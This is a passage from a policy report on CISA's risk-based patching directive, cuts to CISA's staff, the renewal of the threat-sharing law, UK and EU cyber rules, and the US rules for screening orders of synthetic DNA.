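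One wrong database entry can greatly change a patching deadline. If a flaw that is not on the KEV list gives total control of an exposed server, the fix is due in three days if the database lists the attack as automatable, and in 14 if it lists the attack as impossible to automate. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that such information may be incomplete or hard to verify. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services, addresses this by requiring cloud companies to assume that an attack is automatable unless they have evidence that it is not.

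The KEV list also has a built-in delay, because a flaw is added only after attackers have used it. In Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), experts recommend adding forecasts such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. The US standards agency NIST has also proposed a measure of how likely it is that attackers have already used an unlisted flaw.

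On 21 October 2026, Cisco published an advisory about a flaw in Expressway, its product for video meetings and calls. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*, CISA listed the flaw on 20 November, after reports of attacks, and gave agencies until 23 November to fix it. An agency that waited for the listing could have stayed vulnerable for 33 days after the advisory without missing a deadline. Under the new table, agencies have 14 days to fix a flaw that gives attackers total control of an exposed system, even if CISA hasn't listed it. Counted from Cisco's advisory, that deadline would have been 4 November, 16 days before the listing.

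### A worked example: 10,000 flaws

CISA tested the new rules on the records of one large, unnamed civilian agency. About 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities would have been due in three days, and more than 60% could have waited for the next upgrade. The rest, at most about 39%, would have been due in 14 or 60 days.

Fixing the 100 urgent flaws within the three-day limit takes about 33 repairs a day. The 3,900 take 65 a day if all of them are due in 60 days, and about 279 a day if all are due in 14. Most of the work is therefore in the middle tiers, although the three-day limit has had most of the attention. These figures come from a single agency and treat every flaw as the same amount of work, though one patch may close several flaws and one flaw may affect thousands of machines.

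Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, hopes that putting off low-risk repairs will free enough time for the urgent ones. Whether it does depends on how fast new flaws arrive:

backlog after t months = starting backlog + (new flaws per month − repairs per month) × t

Take an invented agency that learns of 1,000 new flaws a month and can repair 500.

| | New flaws needing repair each month | Repairs each month | Change in backlog each month |
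|---|---|---|---|
| Agency repairs everything | 1,000 | 500 | +500 |
| Agency defers 60% | 400 | 500 | −100 |
| Agency defers 60%, but twice as many flaws arrive | 800 | 500 | +300 |

With deferral, the backlog shrinks instead of growing, unless the number of new flaws rises by more than 25%. If the number doubles, the agency ends the year 3,600 repairs further behind, or more than seven months of work. If it always fixed the most dangerous flaws first, it would still fix those on time, and the backlog would build up in the 14-day and 60-day tiers.

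Deferred flaws can also become urgent. When attackers start using one and CISA adds it to the KEV list, the deadline falls to 14 days. AI makes this more likely, as the PHP case showed, because a flaw too complex to exploit one year may be usable two years later. An agency that defers 600 flaws a month will have 7,200 to keep under review after a year, minus any that upgrades have fixed.

### Can agencies meet a three-day deadline?

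The record before 2026 is discouraging. Two CISA officials writing about the directive cited Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the KEV list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair rose to 43 days, about 14 times the new limit. If that median covers only the flaws that organisations finished repairing, the typical flaw stayed open longer. However, Verizon's figures cover organisations in general, most of which had no legal duty to follow CISA's deadlines.

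Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, welcomed the directive's clear criteria. But Federal News Network quotes him as "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline today. Butera replied to such doubts that CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because agencies could meet the longer deadline. CISA had discussed the new limits with a few agencies beforehand. It can also help agencies with triage, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, and it considers the 180 days a good amount of time to prepare, despite severe cuts to agencies' staff and budgets.

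CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that Beardsley expects three-day deadlines to be frequent, whereas CISA's sample put only 1% of flaws in that tier. Both can be right, because the 1% is a share of all the open flaws at one agency, most of which attackers have never exploited. Three-day deadlines are common among flaws that CISA has just added to the KEV list. On 25 November 2026 it added ten, and eight of them had to be fixed by 28 November, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026). It had already added five others that week.

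That deadline also fell over a holiday weekend. The limits count calendar days, and the three days after 25 November were Thanksgiving, Friday and Saturday. CISA listed the Cisco flaw and two of the Ivanti flaws on a Friday, and gave agencies until Monday to deal with the Cisco flaw and one of those two Ivanti flaws. Counting calendar days is sensible because attackers also work at weekends, but it means agencies need staff on duty who can approve and install a patch even on a public holiday.

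CISA was therefore already setting three-day deadlines in the weeks before 7 December, but there are no compliance figures for the directive yet. For now, Beardsley's doubts seem better supported than CISA's confidence, which is based on conversations with a few agencies and a sample of one. CISA's annual report should eventually settle who is right, but it goes to three officials and may not be made public.

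### What a deadline cannot reach

Some flaws will never have a patch, because old components often stay in use long after their developers stop updating them. In November 2026 attackers began probing a flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, a free component that many websites built with Microsoft's ASP.NET once used for protection. Its developers stopped updating it many years ago, so a fix is unlikely. CISA still gave agencies until 27 November to deal with the flaw, and the security company Mandiant advised replacing the component, according to Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026). Finding every old application that contains it and rebuilding the code can take far longer than installing a patch.

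Even an up-to-date system can have an unpatched flaw. Two days after the PHP patches appeared, the project announced a related flaw in the versions it had just repaired, with a fix to follow in the next regular release. Until a patch exists, an agency can block the attack with a firewall or take the system off the internet. Disconnecting the system can also extend the deadline for fixing it. For a flaw that is not on the KEV list but is automatable and gives total control, the deadline in the table is three days on an exposed system and 60 days once outsiders can no longer reach it. If the flaw is on the KEV list, the deadline stays at three days.

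CISA concentrated on systems at the edge of a network because attackers who are already inside rarely need another software flaw. They more often use stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which are countered by stronger sign-in checks and dividing the network into separate parts. In the first known attack using the Cisco flaw, the intruders broke into two internet-facing devices, used one to reach two more on the internal network, and then searched for passwords. Patching the two outer devices would have blocked that way in, but would have done little to stop an intruder with a stolen password.

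The directive only partly covers contractors. It applies to systems that another organisation runs on an agency's behalf, as Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, points out, but it does not bind contractors directly. CISA has instead told agencies to review their contracts. In October 2026, Nextgov reported that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed patch led to a breach.

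The rules are firmer for cloud companies. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new vulnerability rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP moved the start to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. This is a rare case of one public body's deadline bringing another's forward by months. Companies that do not comply by the end of the grace period will lose their certification, a penalty that the 2021 directive lacked.

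The directive does not bind state and local governments or privately owned power companies, hospitals and water systems, though CISA encourages them all to adopt similar practices. Mondaq's legal analysis calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a standard that every organisation should meet. The KEV list shows why private systems matter. Three of the ten flaws that CISA added on 25 November affect refrigeration controllers, and one of those lets an attacker run commands on the device remotely.

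### Switching off in Britain and India's warning

Garrity told CyberScoop that the American directive joins similar guidance from the United Kingdom and India. The PHP flaws tested all three countries' emergency responses. India's national computer emergency team issued its highest-severity warning on 21 October, the day the patches came out, according to The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026). The US National Security Agency advised organisations to take systems offline if they could not patch them promptly.

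Britain's cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, told Parliament that 32 government services had gone offline, largely as a precaution while staff applied the updates. Switching a service off protects it within minutes, faster than any patching deadline, but the public can't use it until the repair is finished. A government can accept this for a few days and a few dozen websites. It would be much harder to justify for a hospital's records, or if flaws of this kind appeared every month.

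### A head start for defenders

Some AI developers are already using the time before advanced AI capabilities spread to strengthen defences. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and software maintainers access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Patch the Planet, and Calif's researchers used its AI tools in their work on the PHP flaws.

The PHP case shows some of what such access achieves. Defenders had working exploits in early August, more than two months before the public learned of the flaws, and they used the time to write patches and prepare other protections. Cloudflare switched on its defences about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. This may be one reason millions of attempts led to few known break-ins in the first days.

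Most website owners had no such head start. They first heard of the flaws on 20 or 21 October, when attackers were already trying to exploit them. Early access therefore shortens the time it takes to find and fix a flaw, but barely changes the time it takes to install the fix. The number of flaws a programme has found doesn't show how many were fixed or how many of the fixes were installed. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools for organisations that provide essential services but have limited security resources. That could help with installation if those organisations have someone to act on what the tools find.

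These programmes also add to the backlog, since every flaw a defender finds means another patch to install. The extra work may be temporary. Jake Williams of the consultancy Hunter Strategy told WIRED that more old bugs will surface but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". If he is right, agencies face a few hard years while AI works through decades of old code. But newer models may keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, as they did with PHP, and developers keep writing new code.

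## Do civilian cyber agencies have the capacity they need?

Many towns, rural hospitals and small water companies have no security staff who can install an urgent patch or look for an intruder. They often rely on a civilian cyber agency, such as CISA in the United States. CISA lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025, shortly before AI models became able to take over computer networks. It began hiring again in 2026, even as the White House asked Congress to shrink it further. Nobody has measured how the losses affected its work, though many people who deal with the agency say help has become harder to get.

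### What the agency does for others

Suppose attackers break into the computers that control a small town's water supply. The water company calls CISA, whose responders search the logs and find the internet address the attackers are using to send commands. CISA passes the address to other water companies so they can block it. It also scans the internet for utilities with the same faulty device as the town's, and its regional advisers contact those that haven't fixed it. If a bank then reports an attack from the same address, CISA can tell both victims that they face the same campaign.

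A water company cannot spot a large hacking campaign by itself because it sees only its own network. In July 2026, after attacks on water systems in several states, Tatyana Bolton, who runs an industry coalition for the security of industrial equipment, said that shared information lets the government spot such campaigns and warn other potential victims, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

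Small organisations also lack the money to defend themselves against a foreign state. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argues that AI makes this worse by letting attackers with less funding launch sophisticated attacks on "soft targets" such as local governments. MeriTalk reports that he sees CISA as a way to get advanced defensive tools to those targets.

CISA has more direct responsibility for federal civilian agencies. It supplies them with security tools and dashboards, and sends teams to hunt for intruders. Nick Andersen, then its new head of cybersecurity, said in Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2025* (2025) that he wanted agencies to have more tools in common, because responders lose time when every department has a different set.

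### Plans to cut and plans to hire

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in December, according to MeriTalk, a drop of about 28%. Lawmakers and reporters usually say "a third", which may be more accurate for 2026. CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, had a 76-day shutdown early that year, during which CISA furloughed staff and more people resigned. Andersen, by then acting director, told Congress in March that staffing had fallen further but gave no new figure.

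The administration then announced conflicting plans for CISA. Its 2027 budget proposal would cut about $700 million and nearly 900 more posts from the agency. In June, however, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people. That figure probably includes the 329 people CISA was already working on an initial plan to hire.

| | CISA staff |
|---|---|
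| January 2025 | about 3,300 |
| December 2025 | 2,389 |
| December 2025 level after cutting 900 more | about 1,490 |
| December 2025 level after hiring 329 | about 2,720 |
| December 2025 level after hiring 600 | about 2,990 |

The last three rows are simple arithmetic that assumes nobody else joins or leaves. The budget proposal counts posts, some of which may already be empty, so cutting 900 posts might remove fewer than 900 people. Even with 600 recruits, CISA would be about a tenth smaller than in January 2025, and a new employee can't immediately replace someone who spent years getting to know a region's utilities.

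Hiring has been slow. In June, Andersen expected to make about 180 tentative job offers by the end of the month, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). By 9 September, at least 250 people had tentative offers but were still waiting for final steps such as security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*.

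Mullin's larger plan may take even longer. He said the rebuilding would take about 12 months, possibly more, after the Senate confirmed a new director. The Senate has not confirmed anyone to lead CISA since Jen Easterly, President Biden's director, stepped down (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Andersen was still acting director in late October.

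Congress has not passed the 2027 budget, and a temporary measure funds the government until 11 December 2026. Democrats won the House in November and will control it from January. Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic aide on the House committee that oversees CISA, said on 2 December that the new majority would try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and speed up cybersecurity hiring, according to MeriTalk. The deepest cuts may therefore never happen, but CISA has had to recruit while the government was proposing to cut hundreds of its jobs.

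### Was CISA doing too much?

The administration says it wants CISA to focus on defending federal networks and working with the operators of critical infrastructure. Its budget proposal would merge security advisers and programmes that it considers redundant, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. The administration also accuses the agency of helping to censor Americans, a reference to CISA's earlier work against false information online. In 2025 Andersen said CISA should set aside other good ideas until it had mastered its core work.

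Some outsiders partly agree. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity official under President Obama, told CyberScoop that he had seen overlap between CISA's policy and operational staff. Kate DiEmidio, a former CISA legislative affairs director, thought the agency needed to refocus after years of quick growth. But the dispute over CISA's work on false information explains little of what the agency has lost since. James Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, and others said it had largely stopped that work before Trump returned to office.

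Critics say the cuts also weakened CISA's core work. In CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, former officials and companies describe unanswered requests for help and regional offices that lost staff whom local operators knew and trusted. CISA also lost senior leaders in threat hunting and its anti-ransomware programmes. Lewis said the agency needed "surgery with a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". The criticism comes from both parties. Don Bacon, a Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber policy, wants CISA to expand.

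These accounts deserve some weight because they agree with one another and come from people with different politics. But they are still impressions, many from anonymous sources, and some critics have interests of their own. Two of the former officials CyberScoop quotes, for example, now run a firm that sells services CISA has scaled back, such as security assessments. Some industry contacts may also be unable to get meetings because CISA has moved its effort elsewhere, as part of the refocusing the administration promised.

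Better evidence would include how long CISA takes to send help after a call, how many victims it warns before attackers lock their files, and how those figures have changed since 2024. On 20 August 2026, five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the effects of the cuts. They want to know how the workforce has changed over five years, how that affected CISA's programmes, what data the agency uses to plan its staffing, and whether its hiring plans fit its mission. When the request became public, the GAO was still deciding whether and when to do the study.

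### Less help for towns and utilities

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered CISA to expand its AI-enabled defensive tools and to make cybersecurity services easier to get for state and local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities. The order also directs the government's personnel office to expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists (National Law Review, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

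These organisations were losing some of the help they already had. Two centres that pass threat warnings to state and local governments had lost federal funding, and CISA had effectively closed a division that worked with them. Congress also let a grant programme for state and local cybersecurity lapse before temporarily renewing it.

In the summer of 2026, CISA ended six free assessment programmes that tested, among other things, whether an operator was ready for ransomware and could manage an incident. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *CISA cuts critical infrastructure security services, concerns grow over the shrinking agency* that operators now fill in a questionnaire themselves instead. The old assessment modules are still free to download, but a small utility no longer gets a CISA adviser to explain the results.

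Calderone also cautions against exaggerating the loss, because he doubts that CISA's regional staff could ever have reached all of the country's roughly 50,000 small water utilities. No public data show how many operators used the assessments or whether those who did became safer. States and private projects may fill part of the gap. One project, Watershed 250, has begun offering free assessments to water utilities in Texas and plans to expand nationally.

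CISA published a new strategy, *CISA 2030*, on 26 October. It prioritises infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage over "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", meaning general preparation for disruption of any kind. This is a reasonable way to use a smaller staff, because an attack on a regional power grid would hurt more people than one on a village library. But it may leave the small organisations that AI has made easier to attack even more dependent on their own resources.

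Nobody outside CISA can yet tell who will get less help. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026) reports, citing Nextgov, that the strategy does not identify the services that would lose resources. CISA promised to begin reviewing its services within 60 days, by 25 December 2026, and to produce a plan for carrying out the strategy by 24 April 2027. Its first progress report is due in October 2027, a year after the strategy's publication. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* adds that the agency intends to build up its ten regional offices and equip its advisers there to help communities. This would help repair the losses that critics describe, if CISA can find the staff.

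### Two months without Mythos

Anthropic's Project Glasswing initially gave more than 40 organisations access to the Mythos Preview model. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that CISA was not among them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, was using the model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, was reportedly testing it.

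Anthropic had briefed CISA on what its Mythos model could do, so the agency knew about the threat. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA was why it had not moved faster. Politics does not fully explain the delay, since the NSA used Mythos even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). One of them, a US official, said the White House's cyber office had not yet set clear rules for how CISA should use the model. Technology leaders at other federal agencies had privately complained that they were poorly briefed on the same subject.

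The delay of about two months was short by government standards. But if open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber, as AISI estimates, CISA lost between 29% and 50% of the time it had to use Mythos before attackers could download something similar. How much this mattered depends on what CISA would have done with the model, and software makers with access were already fixing flaws that affect everyone. But CISA tells others which flaws to fix first, so it would benefit from seeing for itself which ones AI can exploit. The June order also gives CISA and the NSA the job of working out which models have advanced cyber capabilities, which they can hardly do without access.

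### The law that lets companies share warnings

CISA's warnings depend on companies telling it what they have seen. A company that has just been attacked may keep quiet because its lawyers worry that anything it shares will end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to reduce that fear. The law covers voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of an attacker's server, and "defensive measures", such as a rule for blocking that server.

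Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main protections:

- Competitors can exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law.
- Companies can monitor their own systems for threats without being liable for it, and can share personal information related to a threat.
- The public and the press cannot obtain the shared information through freedom of information laws.
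- Sharing information with the government does not cost a company its trade secrets or the confidentiality of its legal advice.
- Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

The law also limits how regulators can use what companies share, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, notes that companies get stronger protection from lawsuits if they share information through channels the Department of Homeland Security has designated.

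Congress gave the law a ten-year life, and since that ran out it has renewed the law only for months at a time.

| Dates | Status of the 2015 law |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
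| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a temporary funding measure |

Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the February 2026 renewal was retroactive to September 2025 and so covered both gaps. Companies deciding whether to share threat data in October 2025 could not have known that. Even so, Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the first lapse appears to have had little effect on sharing. Many companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections. A longer lapse, or one that Congress did not cover retroactively, could have a larger effect.

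CNAS argues that the law has clearly strengthened American defences by giving companies the confidence to share information they would once have withheld. Wiley Rein credits it with helping the response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that broke into American telecommunications companies. Neither account shows how much companies would have shared without the law. In July, industry groups told House leaders that a newer programme, the Treasury Department's Gold Eagle clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws quickly, also depends on the law's protections.

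The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, over Iran and the bill's cost rather than cybersecurity. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations have asked congressional leaders to keep the extension in the final bill. Republican senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a separate long-term renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech.

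At the start of December 2026, the law and the government's funding were both still due to expire on 11 December. The White House had asked Congress for another temporary funding measure, lasting until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Earlier measures also extended the law, so the next one probably will too. But lawmakers had not agreed on how to avoid a shutdown, as CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports, and a shutdown caused the law's first lapse.

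### Excusing companies that AI overwhelms

The 2015 law protects companies that share information, but it does not excuse weak security. In November 2026 President Trump's AI task force went further and encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. It reasoned that companies may have had "reasonable protections" only a short time ago, according to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. The task force wants the relief to last 12 months, with a possible extension, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a report by Egypt's Shorouk News that relays Bloomberg.

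Accounts differ on whose disclosures the advice is meant to encourage. Shorouk News describes an effort to get AI developers to report serious incidents. CNA reports that the task force discussed how critical infrastructure companies could disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Either way, the advice is directed at agencies, which may interpret it differently or ignore it, and it does not stop customers from suing.

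The idea has some merit. Regulators judge a company by whether its precautions were reasonable at the time, and an attack that takes three hours may defeat precautions that were adequate a year earlier. A company that expects a fine also has a reason not to report an attack, which leaves CISA with less information to share with other potential victims.

It is hard to decide when AI has "overwhelmed" a defence. The AI-assisted attacks that officials described in 2026 mostly used known flaws, so a company that ignored a patch for six months could claim the same relief as one breached by a new kind of attack, and would have less reason to install the next patch. Regulators could limit this by excusing only companies that had fixed known flaws on time and reported the attack promptly. Many companies will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours anyway once a rule under a 2022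 act takes effect, possibly in early 2027.

### Britain's empty posts

British government departments have struggled more with filling jobs than with cuts. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that one in three cybersecurity roles in government was vacant or held by temporary staff in 2023–24. Independent assessors had examined 58 critical IT systems and found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were also running at least 228 legacy systems, which are old and hard to update, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were.

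A year later the government published a £210 million plan with a new central unit to push departments to improve. The government also conceded that it could not meet its target of making every public body resilient to known flaws and methods of attack by 2030. Replacing a legacy system that a department uses every day is much harder than switching services off for a few days, as departments did during the PHP emergency.

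In June 2024 attackers hit a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and two hospital trusts had to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. The UK government announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill the next month and introduced it to Parliament 16 months later, in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would extend existing security duties for essential services to data centres, IT service companies and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. These organisations would have to give a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours.

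### Europe's missed deadline

The European Union's NIS2 directive requires each member state to have a cyber authority and an incident response team, and sets security and reporting duties for organisations in 18 sectors, including hospitals, energy and water. A directive generally binds companies only after their country has written it into national law, which member states had to do by 17 October 2024. The following month, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for not fully doing so. In May 2025 it sent 19 of them a final warning, the last step before it could take them to court.

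Germany's law implementing NIS2 took effect in December 2025, almost 14 months late. The country already had a national cyber agency and rules under a 2016 directive, so it had some defenses during the delay. But thousands of companies that NIS2 covers for the first time had no legal duty to report attacks until the law took effect, so the authorities had to rely on them to report voluntarily.

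## How long did it take to regulate orders for synthetic DNA?

Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer has ordered before making it. In 2002 scientists showed why that matters by making poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Some suppliers began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s, but the first US screening policy with outside verification and serious penalties takes full effect in October 2027, about 25 years after the poliovirus experiment. It binds only people and organisations that receive federal research money. AI has made screening harder, because it can help design sequences that older software may not recognise.

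### From a text file to a vial

DNA is a long molecule made of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Many viruses store their genes in a similar molecule, RNA. A researcher who needs a piece of either sends a supplier the sequence of letters in a text file, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it.

An AI system may make it easy to produce thousands of designs, but a design cannot infect anyone until someone obtains the physical molecule. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, a legal analysis (Ram, 2026), therefore describes DNA suppliers as "the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists".

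Suppose a laboratory orders part of the gene for a bacterial toxin. A supplier that screens its orders goes through four steps:

1. Software compares the order with known genes and looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material.
3. If the software raises an alarm, an employee with biological training reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it.
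4. The supplier ships the order or refuses it, and reports it to the authorities if it still looks suspicious.

The software cannot reject everything that resembles a pathogen, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives. According to Rutgers University's guidance for its researchers, the 2024 US rules treated a sequence as being of concern if its "best match" was an agent or toxin on a federal control list. A gene whose closest known relative was harmless would pass. Vaccine researchers also have good reasons to order sequences of concern, so suppliers check the customer as well as the sequence.

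Human review is the expensive part of screening. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the public radio station KBIA that the price of genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. In a hypothetical case where one order in 50 needs a $100 review, screening adds an average of $2 per order, which is 0.5% of a $400 order but 10% of a $20 one. A supplier that skips the review can charge less, so careful companies lose business unless their competitors have to screen too.

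### Twenty-five years, step by step

| Date | Step in the United States | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Scientists make poliovirus from synthetic DNA | |
| 13 October 2010 | Voluntary guidance for suppliers | About 8 years |
| 13 October 2023 | Revised voluntary guidance | 13 years |
| 29 April 2024 | Framework that makes screening a condition of federal research funding | 6½ months |
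| 26 April 2025 | Planned start of the framework's duties | 12 months |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 orders a revision or replacement | 9 days |
| 5 November 2026 | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) | 18 months |
| October 2027 | NSTM-6 in full force | 11 months |

Industry acted before the US government did. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces voluntary screening software to the mid-2000s and describes the entire history of US screening policy as a series of reactions to events. An early alarm came in 2006, when a reporter for The Guardian ordered parts of the smallpox genome by post, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The supplier sent them, though they were far from a working virus.

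The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance in November 2009 and allowed 60 days for comments. It received 22 responses and issued the final version ten and a half months after the draft, according to its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). HHS wrote the guidance fairly quickly, but suppliers could ignore it, and HHS did not publish a full revision, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), until exactly 13 years later. The revision extended the advice to customers and to makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory.

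*Double-Edged DNA*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued for keeping the rules voluntary. It held that industry standards backed by government would work better than regulations, which are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly. This was reasonable when the industry was young and already writing its own software. But the voluntary guidance was also hard to change, since it stood for 13 years.

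The 2024 framework was the first attempt to attach a consequence to not screening orders. It would require researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* told customers to expect this requirement from 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to revise or replace the framework. The order called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium strongly supported that goal in its response (EBRC, 2025).

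The president's order gave officials three months, until early August 2025, to do the job. The White House missed that deadline by 15 months, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The job therefore took about 18 months.

Suppliers spent that time preparing for a standard that the government had already decided to change. On 13 October 2026, the standard was due to widen from sequences that resemble a listed pathogen to sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before that date, Ram reported that officials had not yet issued the promised guidance on applying the wider standard. The White House replaced the whole framework 23 days after the change was due. A supplier that had waited would have avoided some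 work, which gives suppliers a reason to wait before the next deadline.

About seven of the roughly 25 years passed before HHS published its draft guidance, by which time officials had clearly accepted the problem. The government took another 14 and a half years to make screening a condition of funding. Putting that decision into practice will have taken three and a half more, if the October 2027 date holds. Deciding to make screening compulsory therefore took the longest, and the decision came long after officials knew about the problem and suppliers had tools to deal with it.

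### What the 2026 policy requires

NSTM-6 applies directly to buyers. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, including through another organisation's grant, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from "Adherent Suppliers". A supplier can refuse to take part, but it then loses the business of every federally funded laboratory.

To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Several companies can meet these duties jointly, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the CITI Program, a research-training provider. A small supplier could therefore pay a specialist to do the screening. HHS and the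 Department of Agriculture will keep the public list of qualifying suppliers.

The biggest change from 2024 is that someone other than the supplier checks the work.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | The supplier's own declaration | NIST verifies screeners, and HHS lists suppliers |
| Tests | No central testing | NIST runs mock attacks on screeners and suppliers |
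| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Sequences of concern | Suppliers apply a federal definition | NIST maintains the list and the algorithm |

The first row matters because a supplier can honestly declare that it screens orders while using software that misses dangerous ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025) lists six duties for suppliers under the old framework, the first of which was to attest that they were following it. Customers had no easy way to tell how good a supplier's screening was.

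Direct reporting addresses a different weakness. If a supplier refuses an order without reporting it, the customer may be free to try another company that doesn't know about the refusal. A report gives investigators a chance to connect the two orders, but only if someone reads it promptly. NIST still has to standardise the timelines and procedures for reporting.

The rules for benchtop machines extend screening to DNA that the machines' owners print themselves. A company filling an ordinary order sees the sequence before it makes the DNA, but a company selling a benchtop machine may see only the sale, and the owner can print many sequences afterwards. Under NSTM-6, the machine must get a screener's approval for each job. It may work offline only in limited cases, under conditions that NIST has verified.

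A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. NSTM-6 also links compliance to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. NTI adds that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university with hundreds of laboratories therefore has good reason to control their purchases centrally, even if each order is small and harmless.

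### Tempered praise

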